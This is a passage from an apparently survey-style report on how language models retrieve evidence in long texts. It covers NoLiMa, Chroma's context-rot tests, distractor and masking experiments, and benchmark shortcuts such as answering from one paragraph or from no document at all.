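Effective length is a rough measure, though, and the raw scores at each length are safer to compare. The tested lengths double each time, so a difference of a few points can double the result. GPT-4o, for example, missed its threshold at 16,000 tokens by 2.8 points. A low base score also makes the threshold easier to reach. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a longer effective length than Gemini 1.5 Pro in the table, yet scored lower at both 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Because the base score takes the best of three results for each pair, random variation also pushes it up a little.

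### Hops, word order and position

Accuracy falls more with length on two-hop questions than on one-hop questions. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o correctly answered 79.8% of the one-hop questions and 57.4% of the two-hop questions, although its base score was 99.3% on both.

Models also did worse when the landmark came before the name, as in a needle saying that the Semper Opera House is next to where Yuki lives. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that this happens because attention lets a token draw only on earlier text. If "Yuki" comes first, the tokens for the opera house can carry information about Yuki, and the model can find the name there when asked about Dresden. Those tokens can't contain the name when the opera house comes first, so the model has to connect the question to the name through a weaker link. The researchers did not look inside a model to check this.

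One experiment with Llama 3.3 70B tested whether the needle's distance from the question causes the decline. It kept every needle in the last 2,000 tokens while the text before them grew, so that the distance stayed the same. On two-hop questions, accuracy hardly changed with the needle's position inside those 2,000 tokens, but it fell clearly as the whole text got longer. Since the distance was the same at every length, it can't explain this drop, but competition for attention can, because every added token takes a share.

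One-hop questions followed a more familiar pattern, with accuracy dipping when the needle was in the middle of a 32,000-token text and recovering towards the ends. On two-hop questions, long texts lowered accuracy even when the needle was at the beginning or end, where models usually do well.

### Putting the match back

If missing word matches cause the decline, restoring them should remove it. Modarressi and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. In the direct version, the question names the Semper Opera House, as the needle does. In the multiple-choice version, the question still asks about Dresden or Saxony, but four characters' names follow it, one from the needle and three from the surrounding text.

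| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct wording | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| One-hop | 84.1% | 73.2% | 56.2% |
| One-hop with four names | 98.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| Two-hop | 57.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Two-hop with four names | 96.3% | 94.6% | 87.2% |

The model answers 98.5% of questions that repeat the needle's keyword and 25.9% of questions two hops away from it. The first result shows that the model can reach any part of a 32,000-token text. But direct questions both repeat the keyword and remove a knowledge step, since a model asked about the opera house doesn't need to know which city the opera house is in. Part of the gap could therefore come from that extra step.

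The multiple-choice version scores 87.2% even though it keeps that step. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the literal match between the listed name and the name in the needle, but the list also narrows the choice to four names. A model that knew the answer to 25.9% of the questions and guessed among the four names on the rest would score 25.9 + 74.1/4, or about 44%. Blind guessing therefore doesn't explain the other 43 points.

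The names probably help because the model can find all four by literal matching and compare the passages where they appear, instead of searching 32,000 tokens for a sentence that bears on Saxony. That fits the researchers' explanation, but a model could also answer correctly without making any connection to Saxony. The correct name occurs only in the needle, while the other three belong to characters in the books and may appear many times, so the model could pick the name that looks out of place. Using four inserted names, each in a sentence of its own, would rule this out.

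In the opposite experiment, the researchers added a sentence that contained the question's keyword but didn't help answer it, such as "There was an article about Dresden in the daily newspaper". The sentence named no character, so it couldn't be mistaken for an answer. They placed it at least a fifth of the text's length away from the needle and never near the beginning or end. GPT-4o's effective length still fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000, and Llama 3.3 70B did even worse. Their base scores also dropped, to 93.8% and 84.4%, so the added sentence hurt performance somewhat in short texts too.

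This is strong evidence that a repeated keyword can draw a model away from the passage that supports the answer. A sentence of the same form about another city would have shown how much of the harm comes from the keyword and how much comes from adding any out-of-place sentence. In the tunnel item, the sentence on page 41 goes further than the newspaper sentence because it both repeats the question's words and gives a figure. Separate experiments are needed to test the effect of rival statements like this.

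### Writing out the reasoning

Oskin's models improved greatly when they named the thing before looking it up, so step-by-step reasoning ought to help on NoLiMa too.

Letting a model write a few sentences before answering helps, but less than one might expect. When Llama 3.3 70B could write up to three sentences first, its score on two-hop questions rose from 70.7% to 82.4% at 4,000 tokens and from 25.9% to 34.3% at 32,000 tokens. On one-hop questions at 32,000 tokens, the gain was 4.4 points.

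According to Modarressi and colleagues, the model has little to reason from because the questions don't break down into simpler ones. "Which character has been to Saxony?" gives only one clue. Saxony has many towns and landmarks, so the model can't tell from the question which one to look for. If it starts from the text instead, it has to notice the opera house first, which is the original problem. In Oskin's test, the description fit one thing, and the model could name it.

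To compare models trained to reason at length, the researchers built NoLiMa-Hard from the 10 pairs that had been hardest for the main models.

| Model | Base score | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answer only | 98.3% | 55.5% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short reasoning | 97.1% | 73.0% | 31.8% | 10.1% |
| o3-mini | 98.8% | 52.8% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
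| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.9% | 91.4% | 49.4% | 20.7% |
| o1 | 99.9% | 92.0% | 60.1% | 31.1% |

OpenAI's o1 scored 31.1% at 32,000 tokens on questions that it answered almost perfectly when the text was short. The reasoning models could write at most 1,536 tokens, including the answer, which is a tight limit for models of this type. The researchers also selected this subset of questions based on the main models' failures. This partly explains the low scores of Llama 3.3 70B, which was one of those models, but o1's results were not used in the selection.

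In later runs on the same subset, the top scores at 32,000 tokens rose, with OpenAI's o3 reaching 58.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.6% by July 2025. GPT-4o was an exception to the idea that reasoning is what matters, because it scored 38.5% without writing any reasoning, which was better than o1.

### Is it the wording or the knowledge?

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) objects to NoLiMa's whole design because, by its count, 72.4% of the test's pairs (42 of 58) require outside knowledge, such as which city a museum is in. The test therefore measures the ability to find a passage that shares no words with the question together with the ability to recall a fact about the world.

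A model with a base score above 95% knows nearly all the facts and can apply them in a text of up to 1,000 tokens. But base scores don't show whether recalling a fact gets harder when the model must also search through 32,000 tokens. If it does, some of the decline on NoLiMa is due to harder recall rather than the wording.

Chroma's own experiment, from July 2025, avoids the problem. Chroma builds retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in the limits of long contexts. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 models, and ranked needles on a scale of similarity to the question instead of dividing them into matching and non-matching. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", which requires no knowledge of geography. The researchers wrote eight answers to it as needles, some worded more like the question than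 others. They did the same for a technical question about search software.

To place the needles on the scale, they used embedding models, which turn a passage into a vector so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of a question q and a needle n is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

The cosine similarity between a question and a needle is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction. Averaged over five embedding models, similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the writing question's needles and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the technical question's. The experiment tested each combination of needle and text at eight text lengths, with the needle in 11 different positions.

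In short texts, the better models did well on every needle. As the texts grew, accuracy fell for all needles, but faster for those less similar to the question. The question and needle stayed the same while the amount of irrelevant text changed, so the decline can't come from some needles being unanswerable. The needle's position made no notable difference.

This supports the main conclusion of NoLiMa without relying on facts about museums and cities. Chroma tested many models, but with only two questions and 16 needles, so the evidence is narrow. Similarity also covers more than shared words. Chroma describes the less similar needles as more ambiguous, and a model may have more trouble recognising an ambiguous answer even after finding it. The results show at most that length does more harm when the question and the evidence are less closely connected, whether in words or in meaning.

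### What the surrounding text does

NoLiMa treats the surrounding text as neutral once the filter has removed possible answers. Chroma varied that text too. Its distractor experiment used a needle that closely matched the question and said that the best tip from the college classmate was to write every week. Four distractors gave different tips: one from a college professor, one that was the classmate's worst, one from a high school classmate, and one that the writer used to think was the best.

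A single distractor lowered accuracy and all four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others. In one combination of needle and text, the worst-advice sentence and the high-school sentence appeared most often in wrong answers. The needle shared most of the question's words, so a literal match does not prevent errors when other sentences match nearly as well.

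When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 often replied that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models more often confidently gave a distractor's answer. Counting only correct answers scores both failures the same, although a user would much prefer to be told that no answer was found.

All 18 models did better, on average, when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences at random than when it left them in order, although a needle might be expected to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma doesn't explain why. Because NoLiMa builds its texts from short snippets of different books, the result suggests that a continuous novel or annual report could be harder to search than NoLiMa's texts. The needle's topic had a less consistent effect. In essays by Paul Graham, models found a needle about search software more easily than one about writing, but in research papers the needle's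 topic barely mattered.

Two further tests don't use needles. In one, Chroma took 306 questions from LongMemEval and gave models either the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models reason first improved both results but left a gap. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history didn't give the dates, although it did. These questions didn't avoid sharing words with the evidence, so the gap shows the effect of irrelevant text in general.

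In the last test, models had to copy a text that repeats one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. They had no question to interpret, but their copies still got worse as the text got longer, and some models inserted text that was not in the original. Because the output is as long as the input, the errors may come from writing as much as from reading. Even so, length causes some failures that do not depend on how a question is worded.

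### Models of late 2025 and 2026

Testing of newer models has been patchy. In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) ran NoLiMa on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. The model scored 94.7% at 250 tokens and 45.6% at 32,000. They also closely reproduced Modarressi and colleagues' result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 32,000 tokens, getting 32.7% compared with the original 29.8%.

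Pal and colleagues tried to make the search easier by defining categories, such as buildings or dietary restrictions, in the instructions. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 49.9%, and also marking matching passages in the text raised it to 52.4%. They took the categories from the keywords behind NoLiMa's needles, so the model got hints from the instructions about what to look for. The score was 47.9% when they used general-purpose tags for people, places and organisations in the text and defined them in the instructions.

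The most recent results for large models come from Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They placed NoLiMa needles in texts of 10,000 to a million characters (a million characters is roughly 200,000 to 250,000 tokens). The table gives results for models that were asked only for the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not process the longest texts, so its long-text scores are for texts of 700,000 characters.

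| Model | One-hop, 1 million characters | Two-hop, 10,000 | Two-hop, 100,000 | Two-hop, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69% | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% (at 700,000) | 88% | 81% | 50% (at 700,000) |
| GLM-5.2 | 50% | 63% | 50% | 25% |

GPT-5 hardly declined, and Gemini 3 Flash showed no decline with length, so it is no longer true that every model collapses without literal matches. But two other newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.2 (an open model from 2026), still lost much of their accuracy.

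These figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores. Banerjee and colleagues used four needles, all about veganism or lactose intolerance, at four positions each. Each percentage therefore comes from 16 trials, and one answer changes it by more than six points. GPT-5's 94% means 15 correct answers out of 16, which is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to nearly 100%. The four needles also seem easier than the full set. GPT-4o answered 88% of their two-hop questions correctly at 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, compared with 57.4% of NoLiMa's two-hop questions at 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 would probably score lower on all 58 pairs too, but these results don't show by how much.

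Banerjee and colleagues also asked models to cite the line that supported their answer. This raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. With citations, Gemini 3 Flash reached 94% on two-hop questions at a million characters. Having to find a line may make a model search more carefully before it gives a name. But GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS-120B often did worse when they had to cite.

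In another experiment that bears on Chroma's objection about knowledge, the researchers added a second sentence that supplied the missing fact, for instance that brandade is a dish made with salted cod. GLM-5.2 then answered 79% of two-hop questions correctly. Without that sentence, it had scored between 31% and 81% in texts of up to 100,000 characters and 25% at a million, also when citing evidence. The improvement suggests that recalling the fact was part of the difficulty. But the added sentence also repeats the question's keyword, "brandade", which restores a literal match, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

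Small models still struggle on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Both models lost only about 10 points over the same range on a question-answering task from RULER, where questions share far more words with the relevant documents. Adjusting how the models encode position based on the question raised their NoLiMa scores at 32,000 tokens to 29.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.3% for Qwen3-4B.

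Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in other experiments but did not run them on the NoLiMa needles. As of early December 2026, GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 models appear to have no published NoLiMa scores.

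## How similar passages lead to wrong answers

The sentence on page 41 of the transport report gives an easy but outdated answer to the tunnel question. Researchers have studied misleading passages since 2017, when reading-comprehension systems worked on single paragraphs.

### One added sentence in 2017

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen published systems on SQuAD, a set of about 108,000 questions whose answers are stretches of text in Wikipedia paragraphs. The best systems scored almost as well as people on the original paragraphs. Jia and Liang then ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

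A program built this sentence from the question. It swapped names and numbers for similar ones and replaced some words with their opposites, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then chose a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the correct answer.

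The systems' average F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This drop somewhat overstates the effect, because the test used whichever of up to five versions of the sentence lowered a system's score most. With a version picked at random, the systems averaged about 47, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

Jia and Liang added a sentence to a paragraph in which John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The sentence read, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". Across the four systems they examined closely, 96.6% of the errors came from such added sentences.

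Exact word matches between a question and the original paragraph could also help a system keep answering correctly. For one system, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared four consecutive words with that paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, which raised its score on the altered test from 34.8 to 70.4. When they then changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph, the score was only 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. These systems were much simpler than today's language models, so the scores are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the method of adding text that doesn't change the correct answer.

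### Rival answers in the same words

Liu applied a similar method to longer texts, using the five small models in which attention on the evidence predicted errors. Each text contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with a question about the river's code, followed by the start of the answer, "The secret code of the river is", for the model to complete. Liu compared four conditions.

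| Condition | What surrounds the evidence |
|---|---|
| Short | Nothing |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence |
| Competing | Sentences of the same form about the codes of things drawn at random from 51 nouns |
| Masked | Filler that the model can't attend to but that still counts towards the position of later tokens |

The last three conditions used texts of the same length, with the evidence in the same place. In texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 0.96 and 1.00 with neutral filler and between 0.11 and 0.21 with competing sentences.

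Most of the harm came from competing sentences that happened to give the river a different code. Some texts of up to 2,048 tokens contained no competing sentence. At these lengths, accuracy across the five models was 0.97 to 1.00 without a competing sentence and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Sentences about the codes of other things did little harm. Liu added up to five of them to the texts, and the number added explained at most 0.3% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost.

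A competing sentence about the same noun matches the question as well as the evidence does, so attention has no basis for favoring either. In the short texts, the heads that Liu measured put 0.51 to 0.77 of their attention on the evidence, depending on the model. With competing sentences, this share fell to between 0.17 and 0.31. The share predicted the loss far better than the text's length did.

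However, the text doesn't indicate which code is right. If it gives the river two codes, 4821 is correct only because Liu chose it as the evidence, and a perfect reader could do no better than guess. How much of the damage this explains can be estimated from Liu's measure of loss:

loss = ln(p_short / p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct code, and p_short is the same probability in the short text. If p_short is 1 and the model splits its probability evenly between the correct code and k rivals in the longer text, the loss is ln(k + 1). The table compares ln(k + 1) with the mean loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

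| Rivals in the text | Measured loss | Loss from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

About half of the loss comes from the task itself. The rest suggests that the model often favoured one code, often the wrong one, more strongly than the text justified. In the longest texts, the river had about 50 rival codes on average, so a random guess among the codes would be right about 2% of the time.

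In the tunnel item, by contrast, a careful reader can tell which passage is valid, because the note on page 263 withdraws the figure on page 41. Liu's experiment shows how badly a contradiction in identical words affects small models, but not whether a model would use information that resolves the contradiction.

The retrieval results are limited to one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a rival, so the effect of the other competing sentences in long texts is unknown.

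In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Gemma-3-4B, another small model. They hid a sentence containing a secret code among 50 others, some of them decoys that differed from it only in the number. In 15 trials for each number of decoys, the model gave the true code 10 times with one decoy, 5 times with two and once with five. Random guessing among the codes would average 7.5, 5 and 2.5 correct answers, so these results are close to chance. When the decoys had their own label, such as "backup code", the model made no errors, even with 100 decoys.

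### When the text settles the answer

Some experiments avoid this ambiguity by using passages that resemble the evidence but don't answer the question. Ghaffari and colleagues gave larger models 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and asked questions such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were about unrelated objects. When the other records were statements in the same form about other characters' castles, Claude scored 88.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 96.7%.

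The models did better when the other characters also shared Stannis's surname, scoring 100% and 98.3%, even though those records had the same form and should have been at least as confusing. The difference may be chance, because Claude's 88.9% reflects four errors in 36 answers, and more than a third of all calls to Claude had failed.

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) placed a passage that answered a factual question in a text of up to 128,000 tokens. They kept the length fixed and varied the proportion of filler passages that were on the question's topic. The on-topic passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model had removed any that contained the answer. The other filler was either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about grass and sky.

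A small share of on-topic passages caused much of the drop in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, with the repeated sentences making up the rest of the filler, 58% of the total drop had occurred by the time on-topic passages reached 10% of the filler. If each passage did the same harm, that figure would be 10%. The pattern appeared in most combinations of model and question set, including with an 80-billion-parameter model. But 10% of 128,000 tokens is about a hundred passages, so the result doesn't show how much harm one or two would do.

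Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by softmax, which turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. They measured the scores in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B and found that, on average, a token in an on-topic passage had about 340 times the weight of a token in the repeated sentences. By this estimate, on-topic passages that make up 10% of the filler already receive about 97% of the attention that goes to filler, so adding more of them changes little.

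In the same study, unrelated passages also seemed to lower accuracy. In one series, the researchers kept about 26,000 tokens of on-topic passages and removed random passages, which shortened the text from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens. Accuracy improved about as much as when they removed on-topic passages. The gain must have come from removing unrelated text, even though such text should have little influence according to the attention estimate. Liu's neutral filler barely lowered accuracy, but it consisted of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. Wikipedia passages contain names and dates that could be mistaken for an answer, which may explain the difference.

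In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested how similar passages affect answers in texts of only about 1,500 tokens. They took SQuAD questions and put an excerpt with the answer among 19 others that a word-matching search had ranked highly. The small model Phi-2 matched the reference answer exactly on 52.5% of the questions when given the right excerpt alone, and on 24.5% when given all 20. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less similar excerpts raised the second figure to only 30.5%. Similarity clearly mattered, but the experiment can't show whether the remaining loss came from the four similar excerpts that were left or from the number of excerpts.

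### Does length do harm on its own?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that a long input hurts a model's performance even when nothing in it competes with the evidence. They put a problem at the start of a text and the question at the end, and masked all the filler in between so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

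| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Llama-3.1-8B, masked | Mistral-7B, no filler | Mistral-7B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Since the models could see only the problem and the question, Du and colleagues attribute the drop to length alone.

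Liu disputes this because masked tokens still count towards position. Masking leaves the evidence and the question 30,000 positions apart with nothing between them, which never happens in training. Liu tested the objection on the secret-code task by using the same filler both visible and masked. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.96 to 0.99 with the filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked. If masking only removed distraction, the masked scores should be at least as high as the visible ones, so the masking itself caused errors, at least in this task.

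Looking up a code is much simpler than solving a problem, however, and Liu's evidence on problem-solving is more limited. Liu repeated Du and colleagues' masking experiment on MMLU with two models and found similar drops of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with the text masked and 36.0% with blank space. Visible text again did the least harm, but Du and colleagues found their largest drops at longer lengths, which this comparison doesn't cover.

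Du and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on masking, in which they put the problem next to the question and blank space before both. This removed the gap in position between the problem and the question, yet at 30,000 tokens Llama-3.1-8B still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17. But Liu's result of 36.0% suggests that blank space can hurt performance by itself, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

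Another test used ordinary essays as filler. When asked to recite the problem from a text of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without error, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. The recitation was a separate request, and a model that can copy a problem when asked may still be distracted from it while answering.

As a remedy, the researchers had the model copy out the relevant text and then answer from the copy in a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral-7B's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% at about 26,000 tokens. The long text evidently kept the model from using information it could find, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect came from the text's length and how much from the essays.

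Liu's result that added length does little harm therefore applies to a narrow case. The secret-code question repeats the evidence almost word for word, and such a strong match can stand out even in a lot of neutral text. NoLiMa showed that models do much worse in long texts when the question and the evidence share no words, even if no rival answer is present. These experiments suggest that a longer transport report might do little to stop a model from finding page 41 but still make page 263 harder to use.

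### Similar distractors and longer reasoning

Writing out reasoning before answering should help a model notice that a passage is about the wrong thing. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on eleven existing sets of questions and tasks. They ran each set without added text, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. They removed any distractors that would help a model answer. The table gives scores on MuSiQue's multi-paragraph questions.

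| Model | No added text | Random document | Similar distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without added text but lost 50 points when a similar distractor was added, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 13. A random document hurt DeepSeek-R1 nearly as much as a similar one, and on another set of multi-step questions it did far more harm, cutting the score from 70.0 to 41.0. Similarity is therefore not the only thing that matters for these models, all from 2025, and a high score without added text doesn't predict which of them will resist distraction.

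Lee and colleagues then sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the question and distractor were. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so more text alone does not explain the extra reasoning. The researchers conclude that models treat similar distractors as useful information and use tokens working through them.

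This explanation is plausible, but the groups mixed random documents, chat histories and purpose-written distractors. The most similar group probably contained mostly purpose-written distractors, which may differ from the others in other ways too. The researchers also gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking arithmetic problems with irrelevant figures added. It attended more to those figures when it answered wrongly, but this is a correlation, like Liu's measurements.

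On NoLiMa, writing out reasoning mostly helped. With a similar distractor, a model may build several steps on the wrong passage instead.

Training can reduce the errors that similar passages cause. Lee and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B both for correct answers and for picking out the useful information in its reasoning. With similar distractors, its average score over the eleven sets rose from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when they rewarded only correct answers. On MuSiQue, though, the model scored lower with the extra reward (20.5) than without it (22.4).

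### What the wrong answers look like

A model misled in this way usually gives a definite answer that it found in the document, such as "£412 million" for the tunnel. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a fact and several decoys with other values among up to 1,000 sentences from a novel. In 40 trials, GPT-4o made six errors, each time giving a decoy's value rather than inventing one or declining to answer. The Claude models in Chroma's tests, however, often replied that they could find no answer.

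Some answers are partly right and partly wrong. Some of Gemma-3-4B's replies listed several candidate codes, and Ghaffari and colleagues checked only whether a reply contained the true one, so a reply that also listed wrong codes could count as correct. In the castle test, GPT-4.1 cited the right record for all 60 questions in which every record had the same form, but it named the wrong castle for two of them.

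## Answering from part of the document, or from none of it

Similar passages lead models to wrong answers. A model can also answer correctly while using little or none of the document, and the grader will accept that answer like any other correct one.

A model could answer the tunnel question in three such ways. If the transport authority built only one river crossing, page 263 may be enough, because a model can guess that the crossing is the Harwick tunnel without using page 41. The model may also remember the figure from news reports. If the item is multiple choice and the other three options are all below £50 million, a model that knows roughly what tunnels cost can pick the right one.

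*Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) distinguishes two cases in language exams. In partial comprehension, a small part of the text is enough to answer the question, and in zero comprehension, general knowledge is enough. Testers can detect both by removing part of an item and measuring how far the score falls. A model's score when it is given the question without the document is called the no-document baseline.

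### Taking away the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured how well systems could answer questions without the real passage or without the real question. They took five sets of questions about short texts and made two altered versions of each. The question-only version replaced each passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. The passage-only version paired each passage with a randomly chosen question but kept the original answer. They then ran existing types of system on both versions.

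| Test | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books, missing name | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Children's books, missing verb | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| CNN news articles | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the children's book test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the 21st, choosing from ten candidates. For missing verbs, the system did slightly better without the story, presumably because the rest of the sentence limits which verb can fit. A weaker system filled in missing names about as well from the last sentence alone (22.8%) as from all 20 (22.6%). On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of puzzle about short artificial stories, the passage alone was enough for over 50% accuracy on 14.

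The CNN and SQuAD questions were harder to answer without the full material. The CNN test replaces all names with neutral labels, so a system can't use what it has learned about a particular person. In SQuAD, a system has to mark the answer in the passage, and Kaushik and Lipton attribute the low question-only score to this requirement. In the question-only test, the correct answer still appeared, but among random words and the answers to other questions.

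These systems were trained on thousands of items of the same kind and could pick up the test writers' habits. Large language models are usually tested without such training, so they have less chance to learn a test's quirks. But they have far more world knowledge, and each new model therefore needs its own baseline.

### One step where the question was meant to need two

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) examined HotpotQA, a dataset in which most questions were meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. In its standard version, a system gets the two needed paragraphs and eight others. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects the bonobo, and from another that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee.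 But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can answer from that paragraph alone.

Min and colleagues built a system that read each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it could not combine them, and kept the answer from the paragraph it scored highest. It reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published result they listed. It still scored 52.1 when each question was cut to five words, starting from the question word ("what", "who" or similar).

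People could also answer questions with part of the needed text missing. The researchers gave graduate students 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared person or thing. Students who had all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. Another group, who had the paragraph containing the answer but not the other needed one, scored 82.1.

The researchers sorted 100 of these linking questions by hand, and only 27 needed both paragraphs. For 35, the other paragraphs offered no plausible rival answer, as with the bonobo. Another 26 contained more conditions than necessary, such as a question that describes a company's founder at length when the company had only one founder. Eight asked for a fact stated in a single place, and the other four had wrong or ambiguous stored answers. The system did worse on questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, and was little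 better than chance on most of them.

Better distractors should help with the group of 35. When the researchers chose eight paragraphs that were likely to fool the system, its score dropped to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after training on such paragraphs. A long document also gives only partial protection against this shortcut, since the system still scored 53.1 when given 500 paragraphs plus the two needed ones.

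These results show that one paragraph is often enough to answer the question. A system given both paragraphs may still use both, and its score on such questions can't show whether it does.

### Answer options that help

In a multiple-choice test, the options themselves can also help a model answer. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, distinguish cues in the options alone from cues that appear only when the options are compared with the question. They shuffled the words inside each option of COPA, a set of two-option questions about cause and effect, so the options no longer formed sentences. A small language model still chose correctly 78% of the time. Some of that success may be legitimate, because a jumbled sentence about catching the flu still suggests why a host would cancel a party.

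Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain from having only a few options per question. They combined the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asked the model to match each question with an answer. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20. On QuALITY, a test on long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%.

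To check whether a list of 20 options is harder simply because it is long, the researchers kept the length but replaced the wrong options with correct answers to questions about other passages. Every model they tested on QuALITY then did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the drop came from having more plausible wrong options.

Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between the two scores elimination credit. Some of it may still depend on the document, because a model may rule out an option after reading the passage. But weaker models evidently often chose the least implausible of four options when they could not recognise the answer. When the researchers deleted the correct answers to two of every five questions and allowed "none" as a reply, seven of the eight open models still chose an option for at least 87% of those questions.

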